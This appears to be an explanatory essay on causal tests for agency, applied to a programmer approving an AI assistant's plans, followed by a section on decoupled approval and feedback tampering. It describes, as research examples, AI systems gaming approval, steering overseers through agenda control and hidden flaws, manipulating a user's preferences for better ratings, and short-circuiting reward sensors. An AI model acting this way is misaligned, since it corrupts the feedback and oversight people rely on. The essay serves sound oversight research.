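The method can require a lot of computation. In the comments on a summary of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but each pair may need testing under many settings of the other variables. Ten variables with two values each form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair has up to 256 settings of the other eight variables to try. There can be many more settings when a variable is a decision rule, which can take far more than two values. The paper mentions that more efficient methods exist, but they usually require further assumptions.

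### Terminal edges

The mouse's rule responds to both p and q, but the mouse wants the cheese and values its position only as a way of getting it. To detect this difference, Kenton and colleagues use *structural mechanism interventions*, which change a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its ordinary causes. For example, the experimenter could provide cheese on half of all runs, wherever the mouse ends up, so that Cheese no longer depends on Position. Since this change applies to every run, the mouse can learn that its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese.

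Suppose there is an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. It is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects.
- V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut V off from everything it directly affects.

If an arrow meets both conditions, V adapts to W for W's own sake, and does so because of what V leads to.

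The arrow from q to the mouse's rule is terminal because two conditions hold. First, the mouse still responds to q when Cheese is cut off from its effects, since Cheese affects nothing else in the graph. Second, the mouse stops responding to q when Direction is cut off from its effects. The experimenter makes this second cut by putting the mouse on a random square whichever way it heads. Both directions then give the same chance of cheese, so the mouse has no reason to respond to q.

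The arrow from p to the mouse's rule, by contrast, is not terminal. When the mouse gets cheese on half of all runs wherever it is, a change in the ice no longer affects its chances, so it stops adapting to the ice. This means the mouse doesn't value its position for its own sake.

The experimenter has to cut V off as well, because otherwise the test could mistake a river for an agent. Fast water wears the river bed deeper, and a deeper bed slows the water down. If the slope becomes steeper, the water speeds up and the bed ends up deeper, so the mechanism of Depth responds to the mechanism of Speed, as if the river were adjusting its bed to keep its speed down. If engineers hold the water at a set speed, so that the depth no longer affects it, a higher set speed still wears the bed deeper. Because the bed responds even when its depth can't affect the speed, the arrow is not terminal and the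 river is not an agent.

### Reading off decisions, utilities and agents

A second algorithm turns the mechanised graph into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. In the mouse's world, the only terminal edge runs from q to the mouse's rule, so Direction is a decision, Cheese is a utility and Position is a chance node. This is the diagram we started from, now derived from experiments instead of the modeller's judgment.

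Terminal edges also show which decisions and utilities belong together. If a chain of terminal edges connects two variables' mechanisms, in whichever direction the edges point, the algorithm assigns both variables to the same agent. The firm and its customers provide an example with two agents. The firm sets a price, the customers see it and decide whether to buy, and the outcome determines the firm's profit and the customers' satisfaction:

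```
Price → Purchase
Price → Profit ← Purchase
Price → Satisfaction ← Purchase
```

Suppose the cost of making the product rises from 2 to 4. This changes the mechanism of Profit. A price of 5 now earns 10 and a price of 8 earns 16, so the firm raises its price even though its customers' habits are the same. If the customers' tastes change instead, the mechanism of Satisfaction changes, and so does their buying rule. The firm responds to the new buying rule, but if the experimenter holds that rule fixed, a change in tastes has no effect on the price. The arrows between mechanisms are therefore:

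```
Mechanism of Profit → Firm's rule (terminal)
Mechanism of Satisfaction → Customers' rule (terminal)
Customers' rule → Firm's rule (not terminal)
```

No arrow leads from the firm's rule to the customers' rule, because customers see the price before they buy and their best response to a given price doesn't depend on how the firm chose it. The two terminal edges are not connected, so there are two agents. The firm responds directly to its own profit, but it responds to its customers' tastes only through what they buy.

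A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, from a game graph to the arrows between mechanisms. A modeller can use it to check an existing diagram by working out which adaptations the diagram implies, then looking for them in the real system.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that if a system is a causal game and meets five assumptions, their method recovers its game graph exactly. The method finds every decision by testing whether the agent responds to a change in its utility's mechanism. If a decision can affect the agent's utility, the experimenter can make each variable on the path between them copy the one before it, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives 0. The agent chooses 1, then switches to 0 when the experimenter reverses the utility's mechanism, which reveals the arrow. The method also doesn't mistake other variables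 for utilities. Once such a variable no longer affects anything downstream, its mechanism cannot change any agent's expected utility, so no agent has a reason to respond to it.

The theorem assumes that every agent chooses a best response in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes, but real agents often don't. For example, a mouse might change its habits only when its chance of cheese falls below 0.25. If p drops from 0.75 to 0.25, its chance of cheese falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so it keeps heading right and the experimenter sees no adaptation. Lowering p to 0 would reduce the chance to 0.1, and the mouse would adapt, showing that it is an agent. Strong interventions can therefore reveal some agents that are not fully rational, but not agents that never learn of the interventions.

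Agents must also break ties consistently. Suppose the mouse gets cheese on half of all runs wherever it is, so both directions are equally good. If the mouse happens to switch from right to left just as the experimenter changes the ice, it will seem to care about its position for its own sake. The algorithm would then label Position as a utility.

The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. If the experimenter could only vary p and q between 0.6 and 0.9, heading right would always be best, so the mouse would never change its rule and the method would find no agent.

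Another assumption is that terminal edges lead only into the mechanisms of decisions. If some other process met both conditions for a terminal edge, the algorithm would wrongly label it a decision. It is hard to say what such a process would be, since the method uses no other evidence to identify decisions. When Carey asked in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. Similarly, a thermostat fails the test by itself but passes together with the process that designed it. If we accept such answers, the assumption is almost part of the definition of an agent.

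The remaining assumption is that each agent has at least one decision and one utility, that its decisions can affect its utilities, and that the graph of who can affect what separates it from other agents. Two agents who share a utility break this assumption, and the algorithm merges them into one.

The assumption also fails when an agent can benefit only through its reputation. Suppose a bakery's customers cannot judge the bread before they buy it, and good bread costs no more to bake than bad. The quality of today's bread has no effect on today's revenue. But customers buy because the bread is usually good, so the bakery's general rule for choosing quality does affect its revenue. The algorithm labels both quality and revenue as chance nodes and fails to identify the bakery as an agent. The test would also miss an assistant that behaves well at night to win easier approval during the day,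 if the graph covered only one day and night.

Kenton and colleagues consider this last assumption the most restrictive and call the others more benign. But the assumption that agents choose best responses seems less benign than that when one of the agents is a person. Someone who approves their fiftieth request of the day with barely a glance is not choosing a best response, and might not react to a change they would care about if they noticed it.

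Under weaker conditions, the method still finds a decision if the graph includes something the agent is trying to influence, the experimenter can change which policy is best for influencing it, and the agent can respond. But it may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. The journal version's abstract, reprinted in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues' *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), limits the claim to "a given set of variables" and "certain assumptions".

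### Prediction, compression and adaptation

The test draws on Dennett's intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent really has beliefs. He says the strategy works for chess computers and thermostats, and to some extent even for lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that agents act for reasons. If a system acts for a reason, removing the reason should change what it does, so they test for agency with an experiment instead of relying on successful prediction.

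Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation that needs no experiments. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent pursues a goal, perhaps with some mistakes. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible devices, and M_g the same for many possible goals. If the two explanations are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

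```
P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)
```

One experiment applied this calculation to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the calculation favoured an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. It still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured a device, since a simple reaction explained each movement.

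An explanation that makes behaviour more probable also allows a shorter description of it, so Kenton and colleagues treat this as a definition of agency by compression. They object that it cannot work where there are few possible behaviours. The mouse can only go left or right, and "always head right" is already so short that mentioning the cheese cannot shorten it. They also object that the calculation uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

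The objection about the rock is strong if the observer sees only one environment, but much weaker if the ice and the cheese vary while the observer watches. A list of which way the mouse heads in every combination of conditions soon becomes longer than "it wants the cheese", and the observer can also see that the rock doesn't adapt. However, the observer then has to rely on changes that happen on their own, where an experimenter would make them on purpose. The calculation still has an advantage when nobody can intervene, and it produces a probability instead of a yes or no.

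Adaptation can also be a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts. If p falls to 0.25 and the mouse keeps heading right, its chance of getting cheese is 0.3 when it could be 0.7. The shortfall of 0.4, called regret, measures how badly the mouse has adapted so far.

A more recent definition allows more systems to count as agents. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, call a variable's mechanism an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function. They note that anything is an agent if its utility is constant, since every response is then equally good. This would include the rock. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour also changes in response to other mechanisms. This excludes the rock but not the river bed, which changes with the slope and can also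 have a constant utility. Kenton and colleagues' stricter requirement, that the response stop once it has no effect, distinguishes adapting for a reason from merely changing.

### Could anyone run the experiment?

Carey doubts that the method is a full procedure for identifying agents, because a physical system does not come with its variables divided into ordinary ones and mechanisms. Somebody has to decide what counts as a policy. Everitt replied that a repeated game provides a natural division, as in the example of the learner and the levers. This is a good answer for systems that face the same situation many times, such as software in a simulation, but it is less helpful for one-time decisions.

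In an online discussion of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov argued that a mechanism nobody can intervene on is a product of the modeller's imagination. Everitt thinks the experiment only needs to be possible in principle. He said its main value is to make informal arguments precise, and he does not expect anyone to run an algorithm that lists all the agents in their surroundings. This aim is more modest than discovering agents from data, but it is still useful because two people who disagree about whether a system is an agent can at least agree on which change would settle the question.

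Leventov also objected to the assumption that rules stay fixed within a single run. People can change a rule after one event. A programmer who finds that an approved plan has deleted an important test may start reading every plan closely that same afternoon. If a run covers the whole afternoon, the graph needs an arrow from an ordinary event to the programmer's rule, and Kenton and colleagues' graphs have no such arrows. Treating each proposal as a separate run avoids the problem, but the programmer's rule may then never stay fixed long enough to measure.

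## The test applied to a human who approves each proposal

Kenton and colleagues' examples do not include a human who approves an AI's proposals one by one. This section applies their method to that case with invented numbers, and the analysis is not a published result. Some published models are similar. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats an AI and its overseer as two players with separate rewards, where the AI decides whether to act or ask. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024) applies causal games to people working with AI. Both start by labelling the human and the AI as decision-makers, whereas here we have to infer those labels from the experiments.

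### Two plans and one programmer

A coding assistant proposes plan 1 or plan 2 to a programmer, who sees the plan and approves or rejects it. The programmer gains 1 if an approved plan succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The assistant scores 1 whenever the programmer approves. If the programmer rejects the plan, both score 0.

```
Plan → Approval → Score
Plan → Result ← Approval
Result → Benefit
```

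If a plan succeeds with probability s, approving it is worth s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 to the programmer, so they should approve it when s is above 0.5. At first, plan 1 succeeds with probability 0.3 and plan 2 with probability 0.6. The experimenter then changes these chances to 0.9 and 0.4 and gives both parties time to find out:

| Success chances (plan 1, plan 2) | Value of approving plan 1 | Value of approving plan 2 | Programmer approves | Assistant proposes |
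|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | Only plan 2 | Plan 2 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Only plan 1 | Plan 1 |

Both parties now behave differently, and someone who saw only this table might conclude that the assistant looks for plans that work. To check, the experimenter holds the programmer's rule fixed and changes only the success chances. The programmer has four possible rules, and the assistant's best proposal under each is:

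| Programmer's rule, held fixed | Best proposal at 0.3, 0.6 | Best proposal at 0.9, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only plan 1 | Plan 1 | Plan 1 |
| Approve only plan 2 | Plan 2 | Plan 2 |
| Approve both | Either | Either |
| Reject both | Either | Either |

The success chances don't affect which plan the assistant proposes in any row, as long as it breaks ties the same way each time. The assistant switches plans between the first row and the second because the programmer's rule changes. Its choice also depends on the scoring, since it would propose whichever plan the programmer turns down if it earned its point for rejections instead.

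By contrast, the programmer still switches from approving plan 2 to rejecting it when the chances change, even if the experimenter makes the assistant propose plan 2 every time. Changing the assistant's rule doesn't change the programmer's rule, because the programmer sees the plan before answering, just as the firm's customers see the price before they buy.

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, introduced the general idea behind this one-way pattern. They call one decision strategically relevant to another if whoever makes the second has to know the rule behind the first to choose the best rule. In their example, Alice considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree because it blocks her view. Bob can see whether the tree is sick and may call a tree doctor. Alice needs to know when Bob would call the doctor, because that affects whether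 the poison will work. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because he can decide from the tree's condition alone.

### The links and the verdict

The experiments on the programmer and the assistant give four links between mechanisms:

```
Mechanism of Benefit → Programmer's rule (terminal)
Mechanism of Result → Programmer's rule
Programmer's rule → Assistant's rule
Mechanism of Score → Assistant's rule (terminal)
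```

The link from Benefit is terminal because the programmer values the benefit for its own sake. If failures began to help them and successes began to hurt them, they would reverse their approval rule. If their approval no longer affected anything, they would have no reason to respond to such a change. The link from Result is not terminal, because a programmer whose benefit stayed the same whatever the result would stop caring about the chances of success.

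Similarly, the assistant values its score for its own sake but cares about the programmer's rule only because approval raises the score. Since no chain of terminal edges connects Benefit to Score, the algorithm finds two agents. It assigns Approval and Benefit to the programmer, and Plan and Score to the assistant.

The success chances affect the assistant's rule only by changing the programmer's. The programmer is therefore the source of agency in this loop, in the sense that adaptation to outcomes starts with them. The closest example in the paper by Kenton and colleagues has the same structure, with one component, the critic, estimating how much reward each action will bring and another, the actor, picking the action with the highest estimate. If the effects of the actions change, the critic updates its estimates, which then changes the actor's choices. The algorithm finds two agents there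 as well.

The verdict depends on giving Score its own variable, even though Score only copies the approval. Without Score, the assistant would seem to value approval for its own sake, and the link from the programmer's rule to the assistant's would become terminal. A chain of terminal edges would then run from Benefit through Approval to Plan, so the algorithm would merge the programmer and the assistant into one agent and label Approval as both a decision and a utility. Leaving out Benefit matters less, because the algorithm would label Result as the programmer's utility instead.

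### An assistant that earns its score from outcomes

Suppose the assistant scores 1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for a rejection. Its score now has the same values as the programmer's benefit, but the two remain separate variables, because the algorithm would merge two agents that shared one utility variable.

The experimenter again fixes the programmer's rule, this time at "approve both". The assistant proposes plan 2 when plans 1 and 2 have success chances of 0.3 and 0.6, and plan 1 when the chances are 0.9 and 0.4. Because the rule is fixed, the assistant is responding directly to the outcomes. It still responds to the programmer's rule as well. When the chances are 0.9 and 0.6, for example, it proposes plan 1 if the programmer approves both plans, and plan 2 if the programmer approves only plan 2.

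The test again finds two agents, but now both respond directly to outcomes, so the loop has no single source of agency.

This assistant can protect a programmer whose rule is out of date. Suppose the chances have changed to 0.9 and 0.4 but the programmer still approves only plan 2. Plan 2 would now be worth −0.2 to the assistant, so it proposes plan 1 and accepts the rejection. An assistant that scores on approval would keep proposing plan 2 and get a point every time, while the programmer would lose 0.2 on average.

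The protection depends on how closely the two sets of payoffs match, and responding directly to outcomes doesn't guarantee it. If the assistant scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it would still respond directly to the chances of success. But it would offer plan 2 to the same programmer, because a 40% chance of a point is better than a certain rejection.

### An approver who always says yes

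Now suppose the programmer approves every plan, whatever it leads to. The experimenter lowers the chances of success, then makes failures worse, and tells the programmer each time, but the programmer still approves. No link leads into the programmer's rule, so the algorithm labels Approval as a chance node and no longer identifies the programmer as an agent.

If the assistant is scored on approval, Benefit becomes a chance node too, because no decision rule responds to it. A failed plan still leaves the programmer worse off by 1, but nothing in the loop now acts to avoid that loss.

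A perfect approval record alone does not justify this verdict. A careful programmer also approves every plan when the chances of success are 0.9 and 0.6, but starts rejecting plan 2 after learning that its chance has dropped to 0.4.

The assistant still counts as an agent, but only because the experimenter can change the programmer's rule. As long as the programmer approves every plan, the assistant has no reason to prefer either one. If the experimenter replaces that rule with "approve only plan 2", the assistant starts to propose plan 2.

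If approval were hard-wired so that even the experimenter couldn't change it, the assistant's choice could never affect its score, and the test would find no agents in the loop. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a simple chain of three variables whose mechanisms don't respond to each other. With approval hard-wired, an assistant that happened to prefer plan 1 would keep proposing it even with a 0.3 chance of success, and the programmer would lose an average of 0.4 per plan.

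If the assistant is instead scored on outcomes and the programmer always says yes, the assistant is the only agent and the only source of agency. It picks plan 2 at first and plan 1 after the change, so the programmer gets 0.2 and then 0.8, the same as a careful programmer would get. Always saying yes is worse than careful review when both plans are likely to fail. If their success chances are 0.3 and 0.4, the assistant proposes plan 2 and the programmer loses 0.2 on average, while a careful programmer would reject both plans and lose nothing.

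### Flaws that only the assistant can see

So far, the programmer has known as much about each plan as the assistant. Suppose instead that half of all plans contain a flaw that only the assistant can see. A sound plan succeeds with probability 0.75, so approving it is worth 0.5. A flawed plan always fails, so approving it is worth −1. The assistant decides whether to submit each plan. It scores 1 for each approval and loses 0.1 for each submission.

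```
Flaw → Submission → Approval → Result → Benefit
Flaw → Result
Submission → Score ← Approval
```

The programmer's best answer now depends on how the assistant chooses what to submit:

| Assistant's rule | Average value of approving a submission | Programmer's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Submit only sound plans | 0.5 | Approve |
| Submit every plan | 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 | Reject |

The assistant's best rule depends on the programmer's answer too. If the programmer approves submissions, every submission earns the assistant 0.9, flawed or not, so it submits everything. If the programmer rejects them, the assistant loses 0.1 on each submission, so it submits nothing. The two rules are now linked in both directions.

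Koller and Milch describe the same situation in a card game, where one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player has to know which cards the first would bet on to infer anything about the card from the bet. In the two-plan loop, the programmer could ignore the assistant's rule because the plan itself contained all the relevant information, which isn't true of a submission that may have a hidden flaw.

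As things stand, the programmer's expected benefit from this loop is 0 in every Nash equilibrium. If they approve more than a tenth of submissions, the assistant does best by submitting everything, and then the programmer does best by rejecting everything. An assistant that submitted only sound plans would bring them an average benefit of 0.25 for every plan it considered.

A different scoring rule can fix this. Suppose an audit finds the flawed plans that the programmer approved and deducts 2 from the assistant's score for each. When the programmer approves submissions, a sound plan still raises the assistant's score by 0.9, but a flawed one now lowers it by 1.1. The assistant therefore submits only sound plans, and the programmer is right to approve them.

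However, the loop still has an equilibrium in which the programmer rejects everything and the assistant submits nothing, since neither can do better by changing only their own rule. Kenton and colleagues assume that a system has exactly one solution, even when rules depend on each other in a cycle, but this loop has at least two. The experimenter can still find the links, because the method fixes one rule while testing the other, but can't tell from them whether the programmer and assistant will settle into trust or deadlock.

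Hammond and colleagues work through a hiring game with the same structure. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and chooses whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes only that choice. The worker gains 5 from getting a job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

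The game has three kinds of equilibrium: nobody goes to university, only some of the hard workers go, or everyone goes. The worker's expected payoffs are 5, 4 and 3.5 respectively. If a lottery instead decides who goes to university, and the firm knows this, a degree reveals nothing about the worker. The firm therefore responds to the change in the worker's rule by changing its own, and its hiring system offers everyone a job.

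In both of these examples, the two parties want different things. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) finds a similar problem between a human and a robot that share the same reward. The robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf in a warehouse. Its sensors detect that the shelf is about to collapse, which the human operator can't see from the floor. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. A hazardous grab is worth −840 on average and a safe one 430, so the operator expects a grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

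The robot can act at once or ask the operator first, which carries a penalty of 100. If the operator doesn't treat the question as a warning, they still expect a gain of 49 and tell the robot to go ahead. The robot predicts this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator stops the grab. This understanding is worth an average of 96 more than letting the robot always act, even after subtracting the penalty for asking and allowing for operators who would not have wanted the grab stopped.

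In the assistant's loop, a lack of trust blocks sound plans because the average submission is worth −0.25, while in Tong's warehouse it lets a dangerous action through. The warehouse operator would intervene without a credible warning only if they thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%. Experience can raise their estimate above that level. Nine out of ten hazardous grabs end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and safe grabs never do, so the first visible accident is conclusive evidence of a hazard.

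### Why the answer is often "both"

The verdicts on all of these loops are:

| Loop | Agents | How outcomes affect the programmer's rule | How outcomes affect the assistant's rule | Links between the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant scores on approval | Both | Directly | Through the programmer's rule | Programmer's → assistant's |
| Assistant scores on outcomes | Both | Directly | Directly, and through the programmer's rule | Programmer's → assistant's |
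| Programmer always says yes, assistant scores on approval | Assistant | Not at all | Not at all | Programmer's → assistant's, if the experimenter can change the yes |
| Programmer always says yes, assistant scores on outcomes | Assistant | Not at all | Directly | Programmer's → assistant's, if the experimenter can change the yes |
| Hard-wired yes, assistant scores on approval | None | Not at all | Not at all | None |
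| Only the assistant sees flaws, and it scores on approval | Both | Directly | Through the programmer's rule | In both directions |

The programmer and the assistant can both be agents, because the test checks separately whether each one's rule adapts to its consequences. A careful programmer passes because they would change their answers if plans had different effects, and the assistant also passes because it would change its proposals if they had different effects on its score.

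There is also a practical reason why loops with two agents are common. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a person and an AI assistant who want the same thing but know different things. In their example, the person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for the job was written for the old system or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

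| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always leaves the decision to the person, the best average payoff is 1. If the assistant decides everything itself, it runs only the code for the old system, for an average of 0.5. The best arrangement, which yields 1.75, is for the assistant to run code for the old system without asking and to ask about code for the new one.

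Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can decide alone with no loss. A designer therefore has good reason to involve both when each knows something the other doesn't. This result is about who should decide rather than who adapts, which is what the causal test checks. But a loop can use what both parties know only if both respond to what they know.

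Three loops in the table of verdicts have two agents, but they behave quite differently when the world changes. Suppose the success chances of the two plans change from 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.4, but not everyone finds out. The assistant always knows which plans the programmer approves, but it doesn't infer anything about success chances from that. The programmer's average benefit is then:

| Who learns of the change | Assistant scores on approval | Assistant scores on outcomes |
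|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Only the assistant | −0.2 | 0 |
| Only the programmer | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Telling the programmer is enough when the assistant is scored on approval, because the assistant follows the programmer's new rule. An assistant scored on outcomes has to be convinced as well. If it still believes that plan 1 usually fails, it proposes plan 2 and lets the programmer reject it. But it can also prevent a loss that the programmer hasn't noticed, which an assistant scored on approval has no reason to do. These differences follow from which rules respond directly to outcomes, not from the number of agents.

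The links also matter for incentive analysis, whose results depend on which parts of the system are counted as agents. Kenton and colleagues report that Christiano questioned such analysis because a plausible diagram of the actor and critic treated only the critic as an agent, and so showed no incentive to influence the world. The causal test shows that the actor is also an agent, so single-agent incentive analysis doesn't apply. An analyst who drew the assistant as the only agent in the two-plan loop could similarly miss that outcomes shape the assistant's proposals through the programmer.

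### Steering by choosing what to propose

Whoever chooses which plan the programmer sees influences the result. One might therefore object that the assistant is steering the process, even when the test identifies the programmer as the source of agency.

Suppose plans 1 and 2 have success chances of 0.9 and 0.6, so a careful programmer approves either one. Plan 1 is worth 0.8 to the programmer and plan 2 only 0.2, and the assistant decides which one they get. But if the assistant is scored only on approval, both plans are equally good for it, and it follows its usual preference, say for plan 1. If the chances switch to 0.6 and 0.9, it still proposes plan 1, and the programmer's benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The assistant has a large effect on the result, but it isn't steering towards any particular result.

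The objection is stronger if the assistant has a stake in which plan goes ahead. Say it earns an extra 0.1 when the programmer approves plan 2, perhaps because its training slightly favoured shorter plans. At chances of 0.9 and 0.6 it now always proposes plan 2, and the programmer gets 0.2 when they could have had 0.8. Outcomes still affect the assistant's rule only through the programmer's rule, so the programmer is still the source of agency, even though they don't get the plan they would have chosen. By rejecting bad plans, they ensure that they get at least 0 on average, but the assistant's choice of proposals determines how much more they get.

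Political scientists call this agenda-setting power. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) builds on a model that Romer and Rosenthal published in 1978, in which a proposer makes an offer that a second player can veto. Suppose the assistant wants to rewrite all of a program and the programmer wants to rewrite 30% of it. The programmer dislikes too much rewriting as strongly as too little, so a 60% rewrite is as good for them as no rewrite. An assistant that accounts for this can propose just under 60%. The programmer accepts, but is hardly better off than with no rewrite.

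A proposer who doesn't know what the other side will accept has less power. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* finds that when the risk of a veto is high enough, the proposer does best by offering a wide menu of options, and the person with the veto often gets their favourite. In the example, a programmer who could choose any amount of rewriting would choose 30%. A team could also require the assistant to offer a menu. If it has to show both plans side by side, the programmer picks plan 1 and gets 0.8, whichever plan the assistant prefers.

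Control over information gives the proposer more power. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), the proposer also chooses what evidence the veto player sees. When the expected disagreement between the two is large enough, the proposer gains by revealing some of the information. A coding assistant has a similar opportunity when it chooses which tests to run before presenting a plan.

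*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) reaches the most drastic conclusion. In their model, an agenda setter makes a series of proposals to a group of voters, and each proposal that passes becomes the new status quo. Under a condition that covers many problems of dividing things up, the agenda setter gets their favourite outcome in every equilibrium, even though the voters foresee what will happen.

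A simplified example with short-sighted voters shows how this can happen. Three team leads share nine hours of computing time a day, and an assistant that wants the time for its own jobs proposes new divisions. Each proposal needs two votes:

| | Lead A | Lead B | Lead C | Assistant | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | A and B |
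| Second proposal | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | B and C |

Each proposal makes two leads better off, but after three votes the leads have three hours left between them. This requires several voters, because a different pair approves each time. A single programmer who understands the proposals can reject them all and keep what they have, so the assistant could not leave them worse off than they started in this way. A panel of reviewers that decides by majority vote lacks this protection.

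The proposers in these political models care about the outcome. Their rules respond to it directly, as the assistant's rule does when its score depends on outcomes, and the causal test would show the link. The test can detect an agenda setter who pursues an outcome if the model includes that outcome, but it doesn't measure how much power the setter gets from controlling the agenda.

An approver can regain some of that power by refusing plans that are merely better than nothing. Suppose plan 1 has a 0.9 chance of success, plan 2 has a 0.6 chance, and the programmer announces that they will approve only plan 1. The assistant with the bonus for plan 2 then proposes plan 1, since approval without the bonus is better than rejection, and the programmer gets 0.8.

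The theorem of Kenton and colleagues rules out this strategy, because if the assistant did propose plan 2, the programmer would do best to approve it and gain 0.2. A Nash equilibrium allows the strategy, because a refusal that the programmer never has to carry out doesn't lower their payoff. Hammond and colleagues show that this weaker standard can add links between mechanisms. Here it adds a link from the assistant's rule to the programmer's, because the programmer's answer to a plan matters only if the assistant might propose it. For the refusal to be believable, the programmer has to be willing to turn down a plan that would have helped them, for instance by following a written review policy.

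## Decoupled approval: rating a different action from the one taken

In the two-plan loop, the programmer judged each plan before it ran. In training, a person often rates the AI's action after the AI has taken it. By then the action may have changed the person's judgment or the device that records the rating. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a way to train on approval despite this. The agent takes one action, the person rates a different one, and training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely.

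Decoupled approval addresses tampering, which means changing the feedback, or whoever gives it, instead of doing the task. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. The assistant might get the user hooked on games, because someone who mostly wants to play games is easy to predict and please. The higher ratings would be sincere, but the user might never have agreed to the change beforehand.

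### Feedback that an action can corrupt

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent always receives the true feedback. Kumar and colleagues drop this assumption in what they call a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state s of the world, takes an action a and submits a query k to the approver:

```
true feedback:      δ(s, k)
next state:         s′, which depends on s and a
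observed feedback:  c(s′, k, δ(s, k))
```

The function c, which describes the corruption, depends on the next state s′. The agent's action helps bring about s′, and this is how an action can affect its own rating. For the personal assistant, s′ includes the user's state of mind. A separate reward function measures how well the agent does the intended task, but the agent never learns from it.

With approval feedback, the query is an action, and δ(s, k) is higher for actions the approver prefers. The approver is supposed to consider an action's long-term consequences, so training can be myopic, crediting each action only with the rating given on that step.

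Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that no method can cope with every possible corruption. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its sensor. If any corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether this reward is false or whether the shower is truly valuable and the reward for baking cakes is false. For every world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the robot observes exactly the same thing, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other.

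Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is *additive* and *query-independent*. In each state, it adds some fixed amount to the rating, whatever the query:

```
c(s′, k, d) = d + c_s′
```

The earlier flattery example fits this assumption, because relaxing the programmer raised the chance of approval by 0.4 whether or not the plan was the kind the programmer wanted.

### Three times to ask for a rating

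In ordinary approval training, the approver rates the action the agent has just taken, so k = a. If the agent presses a button that raises its own score, the high score counts in favour of pressing the button, so training makes the agent press it more often.

Rating before execution prevents this. The agent describes an action and carries it out only after the approver has rated it. The agent may still tamper, but too late to change the rating for that action. Uesato and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval and consider it impractical, because the agent has to wait for a person at every step. It protects the rating from the effects of carrying out the action, but not from a misleading description. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's own description and 98% when shown a trusted display of the action.

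Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the approver to rate the other. For instance, a coding assistant might rewrite some slow tests while asking the programmer to rate deleting them. The programmer can answer later, since the assistant doesn't need permission to continue.

| Design | What the approver rates | Can carrying out an action change its own rating? | Does the agent have to wait? |
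|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after the action | The action the agent has just taken | Yes | No |
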